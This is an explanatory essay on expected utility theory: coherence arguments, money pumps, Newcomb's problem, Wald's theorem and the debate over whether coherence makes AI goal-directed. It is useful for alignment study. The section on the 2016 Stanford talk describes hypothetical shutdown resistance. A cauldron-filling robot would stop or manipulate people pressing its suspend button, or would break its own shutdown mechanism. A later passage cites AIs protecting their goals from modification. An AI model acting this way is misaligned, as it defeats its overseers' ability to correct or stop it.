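# Arbital's "Expected utility formalism": the case for modelling advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer

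## The Arbital entry and the theory it summarises

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent, meaning anything that makes choices, gives each possible outcome of an action a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the rational choice, according to the theory, is the action with the highest total. Economists have used the theory to predict what people do, with mixed success. Philosophers discuss it mainly as a standard for what people ought to do. Writers on AI safety have also used it to work out in advance how a machine far more capable than any person would behave.

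Arbital's *Expected utility formalism* is a two-sentence encyclopedia entry on this theory. One sentence defines the formalism as a probability distribution that links actions to their likely consequences, combined with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers each to the others. The other mentions an open question about those probabilities. Below the text, the entry links to five pages: *Expected utility agent*, *Expected utility*, *Utility function*, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and *Coherence theorems*.

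The one-line blurbs on the links are much bolder than the entry itself. The blurb for *Expected utility agent* reads: "If you're not some kind of expected utility agent, you're going in circles." The argument for this claim is in the linked pages, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which argues that behaviour that does not fit the formalism is self-defeating.

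### How the entry reached LessWrong

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In January 2015 he and a programmer started Arbital. They wanted to build a better Wikipedia, where each page would explain one concept and the software would choose a reading order for each reader. *Arbital postmortem* (2018) is the programmer's account of the project. MIRI received a private beta at the end of 2015. In 2016 the team turned to mathematics because they doubted that a site filled mostly with Yudkowsky's writing on AI safety would win wide acceptance. Many people wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody wanted to write them. At its height the site had about a dozen regular contributors. The project wound down in 2017, and MIRI received its software.

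That history helps explain why the pages are so uneven. *Expected utility agent* still contains a reminder to add a longer explanation.

In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, moved Arbital's public pages to its own wiki with MIRI's help. By then the old site loaded slowly or not at all, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). The move preserved an Arbital feature called "lenses", tabs that hold different treatments of one subject. On LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, the main tab of *expected utility formalism* still holds only the two sentences, and Yudkowsky's long essay is on another tab. The LessWrong team also drew up a reading list of the best Arbital pages, which does not include this entry.

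### Scoring an action

In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o given a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the outcome's utility.

Arbital's *Expected utility agent* gives the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome with utility 20, a 25% chance of one with utility 35, and a 25% chance of one with utility 45. Its expected utility is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25 = 30, so the agent would choose it over a guaranteed outcome with utility 28 but not over one with utility 31. The utilities can represent any values, and the page's examples are selfishness, altruism and paperclips (a stock example in AI safety of a pointless goal that a machine might pursue).

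Utilities have to do more than rank outcomes, because the sizes of the gaps between them can change which action the formula recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Suppose that staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should leave it. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs to explain what the gaps measure.

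### Preferences that go in circles

Even the bare ordering needs some defence, because to prefer one thing to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing, and that definition allows preferences to run in a loop. Yudkowsky's essay begins with someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits this person, because it would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

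So far this is only a complaint that the person does not fit the mathematics, and the person might reasonably shrug. The essay's answer is to show what the loop costs:

1. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one penny to have pineapple instead.
2. Before the pineapple slice arrives, someone offers onion in its place for free. The diner prefers onion and accepts.
3. Someone then offers mushroom in place of the onion, also for free. The diner prefers mushroom and accepts.

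The diner now has the original mushroom slice back but one penny less. This is called a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it with what it started with, minus some money. The diner has also followed a dominated strategy, which means that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Here the alternative was to refuse every trade. Philosophers have made arguments of this kind since the 1950s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) recounts, and they usually add that the trader can repeat the trades until the victim has nothing left.

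The argument assumes that the diner cares enough about toppings to pay a penny, likes having pennies, and judges each offer on its own without looking ahead to the next. Under these assumptions, any consistent ranking of the toppings blocks the pump. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and the argument gives no reason to favour one over the others.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

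A consistent ranking gives the order of someone's preferences but not how much better one option is than another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these differences with lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. This person compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If a tiny chance of Cardiff had been enough, Bangkok would have been barely better than Amsterdam.

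This procedure takes for granted that people value a lottery at its expected utility, which is the very thing in question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern closed the gap with a theorem that begins from preferences alone. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The pizza eater breaks this axiom.
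- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

Continuity seems objectionable only when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people would say they wouldn't risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet they will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. Completeness and independence have attracted more serious objections, some aimed directly at the case for modelling advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer.

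The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries built from them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. An agent's preferences over these satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The preferences determine U except for its scale and zero point, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, gives a function that describes the same preferences. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and the preferences stay the same, just as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm the day is. These changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so Bangkok is three times as far from Amsterdam as it is from Cardiff on both scales. It follows that no outcome has an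 absolute amount of utility, and that one agent's utilities can't be compared with another's without some further assumption.

Results of this type are called representation theorems because they prove that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as maximizing some expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with whatever the agent already wants and showed how to express it in numbers. They did not show that everyone should pursue a quantity called utility. The four axioms constrain how preferences fit together but not which outcomes an agent should prefer, so a saint, a torturer and a machine that cares only about paperclips can all satisfy them.

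The theorems also don't describe an agent's internal workings. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader warned that it is easy to slide from "can be viewed as" an expected-utility maximizer to "is" one. An agent can satisfy the axioms without storing a utility function or computing an average. The commenter added that the theorems characterise only an agent's attitude to uncertainty, and so have no content where there is no uncertainty. That goes slightly too far, since transitivity rules out the pizza loop, which involves no uncertainty. But the commenter is right that without lotteries the theorems give only a ranking of outcomes and not the sizes of the gaps in utility between them.

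### The "key issue": which probability?

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, most real choices don't come with stated probabilities. The second sentence of the Arbital entry lists "the form and derivation" of the probabilities as a key issue for the formalism. In a classic result on their derivation, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among acts obey a longer list of axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, those preferences determine a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every outcome. For example, a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely.

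Form is the harder matter. The entry describes the distribution as "usually held to be a counterfactual" one, and the alternative that this rules out is the ordinary conditional probability from statistics textbooks. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains the difference with two claims about the Kennedy assassination, which run roughly as follows:

- If it was not Lee Harvey Oswald who shot President Kennedy, then another person did.
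- If Oswald had held his fire that day, another person would have shot the president.

Almost anyone accepts the sentence with "did", because Kennedy was certainly shot, but only someone who thinks a second gunman was waiting would believe the sentence with "would have". In evidential decision theory, P(o given a) is like the "did" sentence: it is the probability of the outcome on learning that the agent takes the action. Causal decision theory uses the "would have" reading, which is how likely the outcome would be if the agent were to take the action, with everything up to that moment unchanged.

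The answers are usually the same. For example, carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it. The answers differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone.

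| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw the agent's choice, whichever it is, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. On the evidential reading, taking only the closed box has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000. Taking both boxes has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so the agent should take only the closed box.

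On the causal reading, the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking only the closed box scores 1,000,000x. Taking both scores 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x), which simplifies to 1,000,000x + 1,000, so taking both scores 1,000 more whatever x is.

People who take one box tend to leave rich, and their defenders think this is enough to show that one-boxing is right. Causal theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality, and that leaving $1,000 behind gains nothing once the boxes have been filled. They also offer a case in which the evidential advice seems silly. Suppose 20% of people who pet a certain kitten have toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, compared with 10% of those who don't, because the infection makes people fonder of cats. A vet has certified that the kitten itself is free of the parasite.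 An evidential reasoner still won't pet it, because doing so would be evidence that they are infected, even though it couldn't infect them. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky credits cases like this with making the causal theory dominant among academics.

He also explains how to calculate the causal probabilities using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, which can be drawn as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. One sets the agent's action by hand, ignores the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only what is downstream. The infection is upstream of the petting, and the prediction is upstream of the choice of boxes, so their probabilities don't change.

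Arbital's introduction to the subject describes the formula with ordinary conditional probabilities as "widely agreed to be wrong". That makes the matter sound more settled than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites several philosophers who defend taking one box, and Yudkowsky is not a causal decision theorist either. He favours logical decision theory, a newer family of views on which an agent should choose as though it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure, wherever that output has an influence. The agent takes one box because the predictor's guess depends on that output, and it pets the kitten because the infection does not. The approach is attractive, but Arbital concedes that nobody had a general algorithm for working out what would follow if a procedure's output were different.

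More axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind are unlikely to decide between these readings. Richard Jeffrey proved a representation theorem for evidential decision theory, and Brad Armendt proved one for causal decision theory. In 1999 James Joyce proved a very general theorem that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, yields either theory depending on how the probabilities are interpreted. Two agents could therefore have preferences that are coherent under some representation theorem, want money equally, and agree on every fact about the predictor, yet take different boxes.

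## The Arbital argument of 2015 to 2017: from self-defeating choices to advanced AI

A consistent ranking is enough to avoid the pizza loop. An expected-utility maximizer also needs numbers for how much it wants each outcome, and probabilities to multiply them by. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues for both as he argued for the ranking, by showing how an agent without them ends up with less of something it wants.

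### A consistent price for a life

In an experiment from 2000, psychologists told people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

Yudkowsky gives Robert $100 million to spend and a long list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves 1, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. Robert doesn't care about money and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he pays for something that costs $900,000 per life and turns down something that costs $300,000 per life, he could save more people by moving the money. If no such move is possible, some price per life must separate what he bought from what he refused. For example,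 he might have bought every option below $500,000 per life and none above it. Robert therefore behaves as if a life had a price, even though he puts no value on money, because every dollar he spends could have saved lives elsewhere.

The price describes Robert's spending, whether or not he has a figure in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may find it taboo to think of a figure, and just rearrange his choices until he can't save any more lives.

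Large options complicate the argument. A programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 a life, but Robert can't afford it. With $4 million left, he may have to pass over 15 lives for $5 million and take 8 lives for $4 million. Yudkowsky thinks the conclusion still holds in such cases because Robert buys the best-value options he can afford, but he shouldn't always do that. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options: one saves 14 lives for $6 million, and the other two each save 10 lives for $5 million. He does best to buy the two $5 million options and save 20 people, although the $6 million option costs less per life. The argument therefore needs options that are small compared with the budget.

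The argument also has to cover people who want more than one thing. Robert might value one ten-year-old's life as much as the lives of five 70-year-olds, and then he would no longer want to maximize the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky uses an example with fruit to show that consistency still matters. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She has bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, and she ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If apples are worth anything to her, she would have done better not to trade.

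Consistent exchange rates would have prevented this, and anyone who has them can express the value of every fruit in a single unit, called utility. Robert likewise needs a consistent rate between age groups, or he could have saved more people in one group without losing any in another.

### Probabilities as betting prices

Yudkowsky then adds uncertainty. He assumes that the agent weights each possible outcome by some number, and he works out which numbers avoid obvious losses. For example, an agent might give heads a weight of 60% and tails a weight of 70%. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for 1 apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and trades 1 apple for a certain 0.8.

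Weights that add up to less than 1 cause the opposite mistake. If the weights on all the possible outcomes add up to 0.9, the agent values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at only 0.99 apples and won't give up 1 apple for them. To avoid both mistakes, the weights have to add up to exactly 1.

Philosophers more often make this point with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a market-maker sets a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event occurs, and will buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. He prices heads at 60 cents and tails at 70 cents. A customer sells him one of each for $1.30, pays out $1 on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 30 cents. If the prices had added up to less than $1, the customer would have bought both tickets instead.

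More elaborate books enforce other rules of probability, such as the rule that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. To put one of Yudkowsky's examples in terms of the weather, suppose the market-maker sells three $1 tickets. The first costs $0.60 and pays if it rains. The second costs $0.70 and pays if rain leads to the cancellation of a match, with a refund if the day is dry. The third costs $0.20 and pays if it rains and the organisers cancel. Its price should have been 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42. A customer who sells him ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes money in every case:

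| | "Rain" tickets | "Cancelled if rain" tickets | "Rain and cancelled" tickets | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

Real bookmakers, by contrast, buy for less than they sell for, partly because an eager customer may know something they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also points out that the argument assumes a link between how strongly people believe things and the odds at which they bet. Someone who is unsure about the rain can refuse to name a price. Yudkowsky admits the set-up is artificial, and treats it as shorthand for a longer story in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer. But even his apple trades presuppose an agent that multiplies utilities by weights, and he still has to explain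 why anyone should do that.

### The Allais paradox

His illustration is a slightly altered version of a famous psychology experiment, the Allais paradox. It asks people to choose between two gambles:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

It asks a separate group to choose between another two:

- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

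Most people in the first group choose 1A, and most in the second choose 2B. There is nothing wrong with choosing 1A, even though 1B pays more on average, because $5 million needn't be worth five times as much to someone as $1 million. But nobody can hold both preferences and be an expected-utility maximizer. Since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, let U($0) = 0. Then:

- Preferring 1A to 1B means that U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million).
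- Preferring 2B to 2A means that 0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million), which contradicts the first line.

The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front of it, since half of 90% is 45%. Changing one's choice because of the coin toss violates independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing gambles. Yudkowsky turns this violation into a loss:

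1. The player sees a switch, currently set to A. In one minute someone will toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails the player gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.
2. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. The player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch.
3. The coin lands tails. Now A means a certain $1 million and B means a 90% chance of $5 million. The player prefers A and pays another penny to move the switch back.

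The player has paid two cents to leave the switch where it was. Had the coin landed heads, the first penny would have bought nothing either, so leaving the switch alone is better in both cases. (A player who saw the second payment coming might never make the first, as later critics pointed out.)

The usual explanation for these choices is that people value certainty. Yudkowsky grants that a feeling of certainty can be worth having, and that a value attached to probabilities themselves does not fit the formalism, but he replies that it is foolish to give up a good chance at another $4 million for one minute of peace of mind. A better test is whether the extra $4 million would improve the player's life by at least one-ninth as much as the first $1 million. If it would, the player should choose B both times, and otherwise A both times. This is sensible advice, but it relies on a judgement about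 what is worth wanting, because a player who really does value the feeling that highly did not waste the second penny.

### The theorem behind the examples

In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs. He says that, as far as he understands it, the "real argument" for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration.

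Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) comes close to one. It considers an agent that doesn't know which of finitely many possible worlds it is in. The agent has finitely many actions, each with a known utility in each world, and it picks a rule, possibly randomised, for how to act on what it observes. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.

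Suppose an agent could be in either of two worlds and has three actions. The cautious action is worth 2 in both worlds. One bold action is worth 1 in world one and 10 in world two, and the other is worth 10 in world one and 1 in world two. Neither bold action dominates the cautious one, but tossing a fair coin between them does, because it is worth 5.5 on average in each world. No probabilities for the two worlds make the cautious action the best choice, since one of the bold actions always has an expected value of at least 5.5.

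Wald's theorem generalises this. Every undominated rule maximizes expected utility under some prior, meaning an assignment of probabilities to the worlds before any observation. Conversely, if a rule maximizes expected utility under a prior that gives every world a nonzero probability, no other rule dominates it.

In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in world one and world two. Because the agent can mix rules at random, the points fill a shape without dents. An undominated rule lies on the upper edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives the prior. In the example, the edge runs from (1, 10) to (10, 1) and falls one unit for every unit across, so each world gets a probability of one half.

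This theorem comes much closer than the coin and pizza stories to showing that agents who avoid waste must look like expected-utility maximizers. But it assumes much of what it is supposed to establish. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* lists "a quantitative utility function on outcomes" among the theorem's assumptions, and *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects to it for this reason. The figure of 5.5 also depends on the assumption that a random mixture is worth its expected utility.

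As a repair, Demski suggests deriving the utilities within each world from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, then treating the coin tosses as part of the world, so that independence follows from avoiding dominated rules. He thinks he can drop continuity as well, though this would mean allowing infinite utilities. The argument would still rely on assumptions about how the agent ranks outcomes within each world. Demski also warns that the case for the theory is weaker when the sets involved are unbounded.

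Another gap is that the prior need not match the agent's beliefs. An agent might be 99% sure it is in world one, yet choose an action worth 1 there and 10 in world two. Given its beliefs, that action has an expected utility of 1.09, while another available action has 9.91. Yet nothing dominates the choice, because no alternative does as well in world two. An observer could describe the agent as maximizing expected utility under a prior that favours world two. So Wald's theorem doesn't show that agents must multiply utilities by the probabilities they actually hold.

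The essay's other example of a professional-grade result is Cox's theorem, which deals only with belief. Suppose an agent reaches the same beliefs whether it learns A and then B, or B and then A. Given some further assumptions, its beliefs can be translated into ordinary probabilities, even if it stores them as odds. The theorem doesn't involve any bets or losses, so it doesn't fit neatly under Arbital's definition of a coherence theorem, in which an agent must either be viewable as consistent in some way or suffer a penalty. The page includes Cox's theorem by adding a class of theorems that only map consistent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure.

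Yudkowsky relies on the number of these results. He compares them to spotlights that all shine on the same structure, and says that no rival to expected utility has anything similar. The convergence is impressive, but each theorem starts from different assumptions. Cox's theorem derives probabilities but not utilities, while Wald's takes utilities as given and derives a prior. Adding more theorems of this kind doesn't produce a single proof that an agent that never wastes anything maximizes expected utility.

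### From wasted pennies to advanced AI

Psychologists regularly catch people in inconsistencies like these. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* explains why a very capable machine might be different. It begins with a version of the pizza loop in which an agent spends $150 on taxis between three cities and ends up where it started.

Many processes would tend to stop this. The agent may notice the loss and change its habits, or its programmers may object to the taxi bills. Reinforcement learning would reward behaviour that avoids the waste, and natural selection would favour it. Nobody has to care about rationality as such or know any theorems, because the losses themselves are a reason to fix the behaviour. Optimization that is strong and general enough should remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than an easily found alternative.

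Perfect coherence would still take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a low probability to a mathematical statement A, then give a higher probability to "A and B" when asked about it, because the question draws its attention to B, a lemma that would help to prove A. This is inconsistent, since "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. The page therefore limits its claim to inconsistencies that people can foresee. If humans can predict a large inconsistency, finding it must take fairly little computation, so the agent could find it too. If it also does enough damage to matter, the agent or its makers had reason to remove it. The agent should then look coherent to humans.

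This is a claim about how agents appear, and Yudkowsky lists several ways it could fail. A training process might produce a highly capable agent while reliably missing one kind of inconsistency, though the agent would also have to leave that flaw alone when improving itself. Some inconsistencies may be harmless and so not worth even a little computing power to fix. The step from "we can't predict any particular inconsistency" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent" might also be mistaken, although he knew of no relevant case where it fails. The argument probably doesn't apply to some unusual designs, and there could be a better alternative to probability theory and decision theory that humans haven't discovered.

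A powerful system might also not be highly optimized. Someone could run a fixed set of known algorithms on enormous computing power and prevent the result from modifying itself or building other agents. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (2015) gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen. The practical ways to build a powerful system tend to involve strong optimization, and a system that became powerful without it would probably optimize itself. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter for human survival will have been through strong, general optimization. It is hard to know how much weight to give this estimate, because the page doesn't define "strong" or "general", and ordinary algorithms are already highly optimized for their tasks. Taken at face value, the estimate leaves a 25% chance that the argument doesn't apply to such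 an agent.

The practical advice in Arbital's page on coherence reflects these doubts. The page says that predictions about advanced agents in general should not portray them as visibly inconsistent. But if safety ever required an inconsistent agent, building one might be possible, though difficult, because its makers would have to restrain both the training process and the agent's own efforts to improve. The page also warns that coherence should not be a "load bearing premise" of a safe development method without further safeguards. This is much more cautious than the blurb about "going in circles".

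### What the model was for

Yudkowsky had already used the argument in a talk at Stanford University in May 2016. MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, begins with the circular taxi rides, the hospital budget and the two-penny switch. He said these examples justified discussing advanced agents in terms of utility functions instead of particular learning methods. In the rest of the talk, he used the model to work out what could go wrong with a machine that nobody had built.

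His example is a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. Its utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The function leaves out everything else that people care about, so flooding the workshop does not lower the robot's utility. The robot also has no reason to stop, because it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket might raise the probability slightly.

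One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the robot's impact on the world. If the penalty counts how many things the robot affects, it stops working once the robot learns about gravity, because every movement affects every particle at least a little. If the penalty instead measures how different the world is from what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, a robot that cured a patient's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway.

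Designing an off switch, or "suspend button", turned out to be just as hard. Suppose the robot gets utility from filling the cauldron while the button is off and from shutting down safely once the button is on. If it expects more utility with the button on, it will try to get someone to press the button. If it expects less, it will try to stop people from pressing it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the robot fearing death or wanting to survive.

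MIRI considered adding a correction term, θ, to the utility of shutting down. θ equals the best expected utility the robot could get from its normal task minus the best it could get from shutting down, so that the robot expects the same total either way. If these are 0.99 and 0.90, θ is 0.09. Now suppose the robot damages its shutdown mechanism, and the best it can expect from shutting down falls to 0.20. θ rises to 0.79, so the corrected utility of shutting down is still 0.99. The robot loses no expected utility by breaking the mechanism, so it has no reason to keep the button working. In 2016 Yudkowsky described the problem as open.

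These results are about agents that maximize an explicit utility function. In a 2021 conversation with fellow AI researcher Ngo, Yudkowsky complained that people usually responded to the shutdown exercises by proposing an agent that was good at achieving things but didn't calculate expected utilities. He had written *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* partly to explain why he thought this would not help. In his view, whatever makes an agent effective is the structure that the formalism describes. He admitted that the essay "has not sufficed to teach them".

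## Does coherence make an AI pursue goals? The dispute from 2018 to 2026

The commenter who warned on Arbital against sliding from "can be viewed as" a maximizer to "is" one also argued that most of what the term "expected-utility maximizer" suggests to people comes from extra assumptions that the theorems don't supply. People tend to picture a machine with a definite aim written into it, like the robot with the cauldron. The commenter doubted that the page's author often made this mistake but thought it was common on LessWrong.

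The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah developed the complaint into a full argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He grants Yudkowsky's conclusion that an agent much smarter than people will look to them like an expected-utility maximizer, but denies that this makes the agent dangerous. In his view, the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, which steers towards particular outcomes across many circumstances, and a maximizer need not behave that way.

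### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's proof applies to any policy, meaning a rule for what an agent does after every possible history. Suppose a robot twitches either its left or its right arm once a minute for three minutes, and its policy is left, right, right. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. Give left-right-right a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. The robot now gets the highest possible utility, so it maximizes expected utility. If its policy had been right, left, right, a different utility function would have fitted it just as well.

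The recipe also covers policies that react to events. A history gets 1 if every action in it follows the policy, and 0 otherwise. Shah's version awards a point for each correct action, but a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out a problem. If the policy sends the robot off a ledge in the second minute, the robot earns two points and then nothing. It could score higher by disobeying once, staying on the ledge and collecting points for the rest of the day. Scoring the whole history removes the problem because a single wrong action reduces the score to 0.

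Shah adds an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and another that follows a table of randomly chosen actions. Both maximize some utility function, but neither seems to pursue a goal. Money pumps don't work on them either. The robot, for example, keeps twitching when a trader offers it a slice of pineapple pizza for a penny.

Shah responds to the objection that these agents are stupid and only intelligent ones matter. He says an agent could contain an excellent predictor of the consequences of its actions and never use it when choosing what to do. He agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such an agent, but the argument then depends on facts about the people or processes that build agents, and not only on intelligence.

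Shah argues that the theorems don't show that people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he has never denied that they are likely to. In a comment a year later he said he expected them to, and he later became more confident of it as deep reinforcement learning came to look like a plausible route to very capable systems.

If he is right, some familiar warnings need rewording, such as the warning that a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function would be a catastrophe. A function that mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe is slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is only a stubbed toe. The warning makes sense only for an agent that pursues some broad aim and has got the aim wrong. Shah similarly points out that Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the usual source for the idea that AIs would protect their utility functions from modification,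 defines an AI from the start as something with goals.

MIRI's results on the off switch still hold, because they concern a robot with an explicit utility function. An explicit function has to be fairly simple, and Shah expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. But the claim that advanced AI in general will resemble that robot now needs separate support.

### States and histories

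The construction depends on what counts as an outcome, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't specify. An outcome could be the state of the world at one moment, or a whole history. If utilities attach only to states, and twitching leaves no trace, then no utility function can single out the sequence left-right-right. But many reasonable goals concern histories. Someone who wants to play a great song all the way through won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they have played the rest. Utilities therefore have to cover histories to represent ordinary human aims, but if they can cover any history, the theory rules out no behavior.

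The choice also changes what a typical maximizer does. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proved that agents whose rewards for states are drawn at random will usually head for places that keep more final states within reach, provided they care enough about the distant future. Suppose one road leads to a single final state and another leads to a junction with three. The best of the four final states lies beyond the junction three times out of four, so most maximizers take the second road. Random utilities over sequences of actions create no such tendency. Four of the robot's eight sequences begin with left and four with right, so neither first move has an advantage, whatever the twitches lead to. Turner's work gives a good reason to worry about maximizers that care about states, but it doesn't establish whether an advanced AI would care about them. Turner also acknowledged that the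 rewards people actually choose may not resemble a random draw.

Shah later gave another argument that the theorem contributes little. If AI is dangerous, it should be just as dangerous in a deterministic universe where the machine can predict everything. That universe has no lotteries, so the theorem yields little more than transitivity, and it is hard to see how transitivity could imply a machine that takes over the world.

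He suggests thinking of the theorem as a compact way to describe an agent's choices. With ten outcomes there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so a full list of the agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Lotteries over the outcomes make the number of options infinite, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, its choices can still be described with ten numbers, one for each outcome. Whether the agent is dangerous depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, which the axioms don't determine.

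### What Yudkowsky was claiming

A reviewer of Shah's post accepted the mathematics but thought it refuted something Yudkowsky had never claimed. On the reviewer's reading, Yudkowsky claimed only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right model of it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* mostly supports this reading. In its examples, Robert wants to save lives and Alice wants fruit before the question of consistency comes up. Shah answered that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, the essay and the 2016 Stanford talk leave people with the stronger impression that coherence implies goal-directedness. That is a fair description of the talk, which goes from circular taxi rides to a robot with an explicit utility function.

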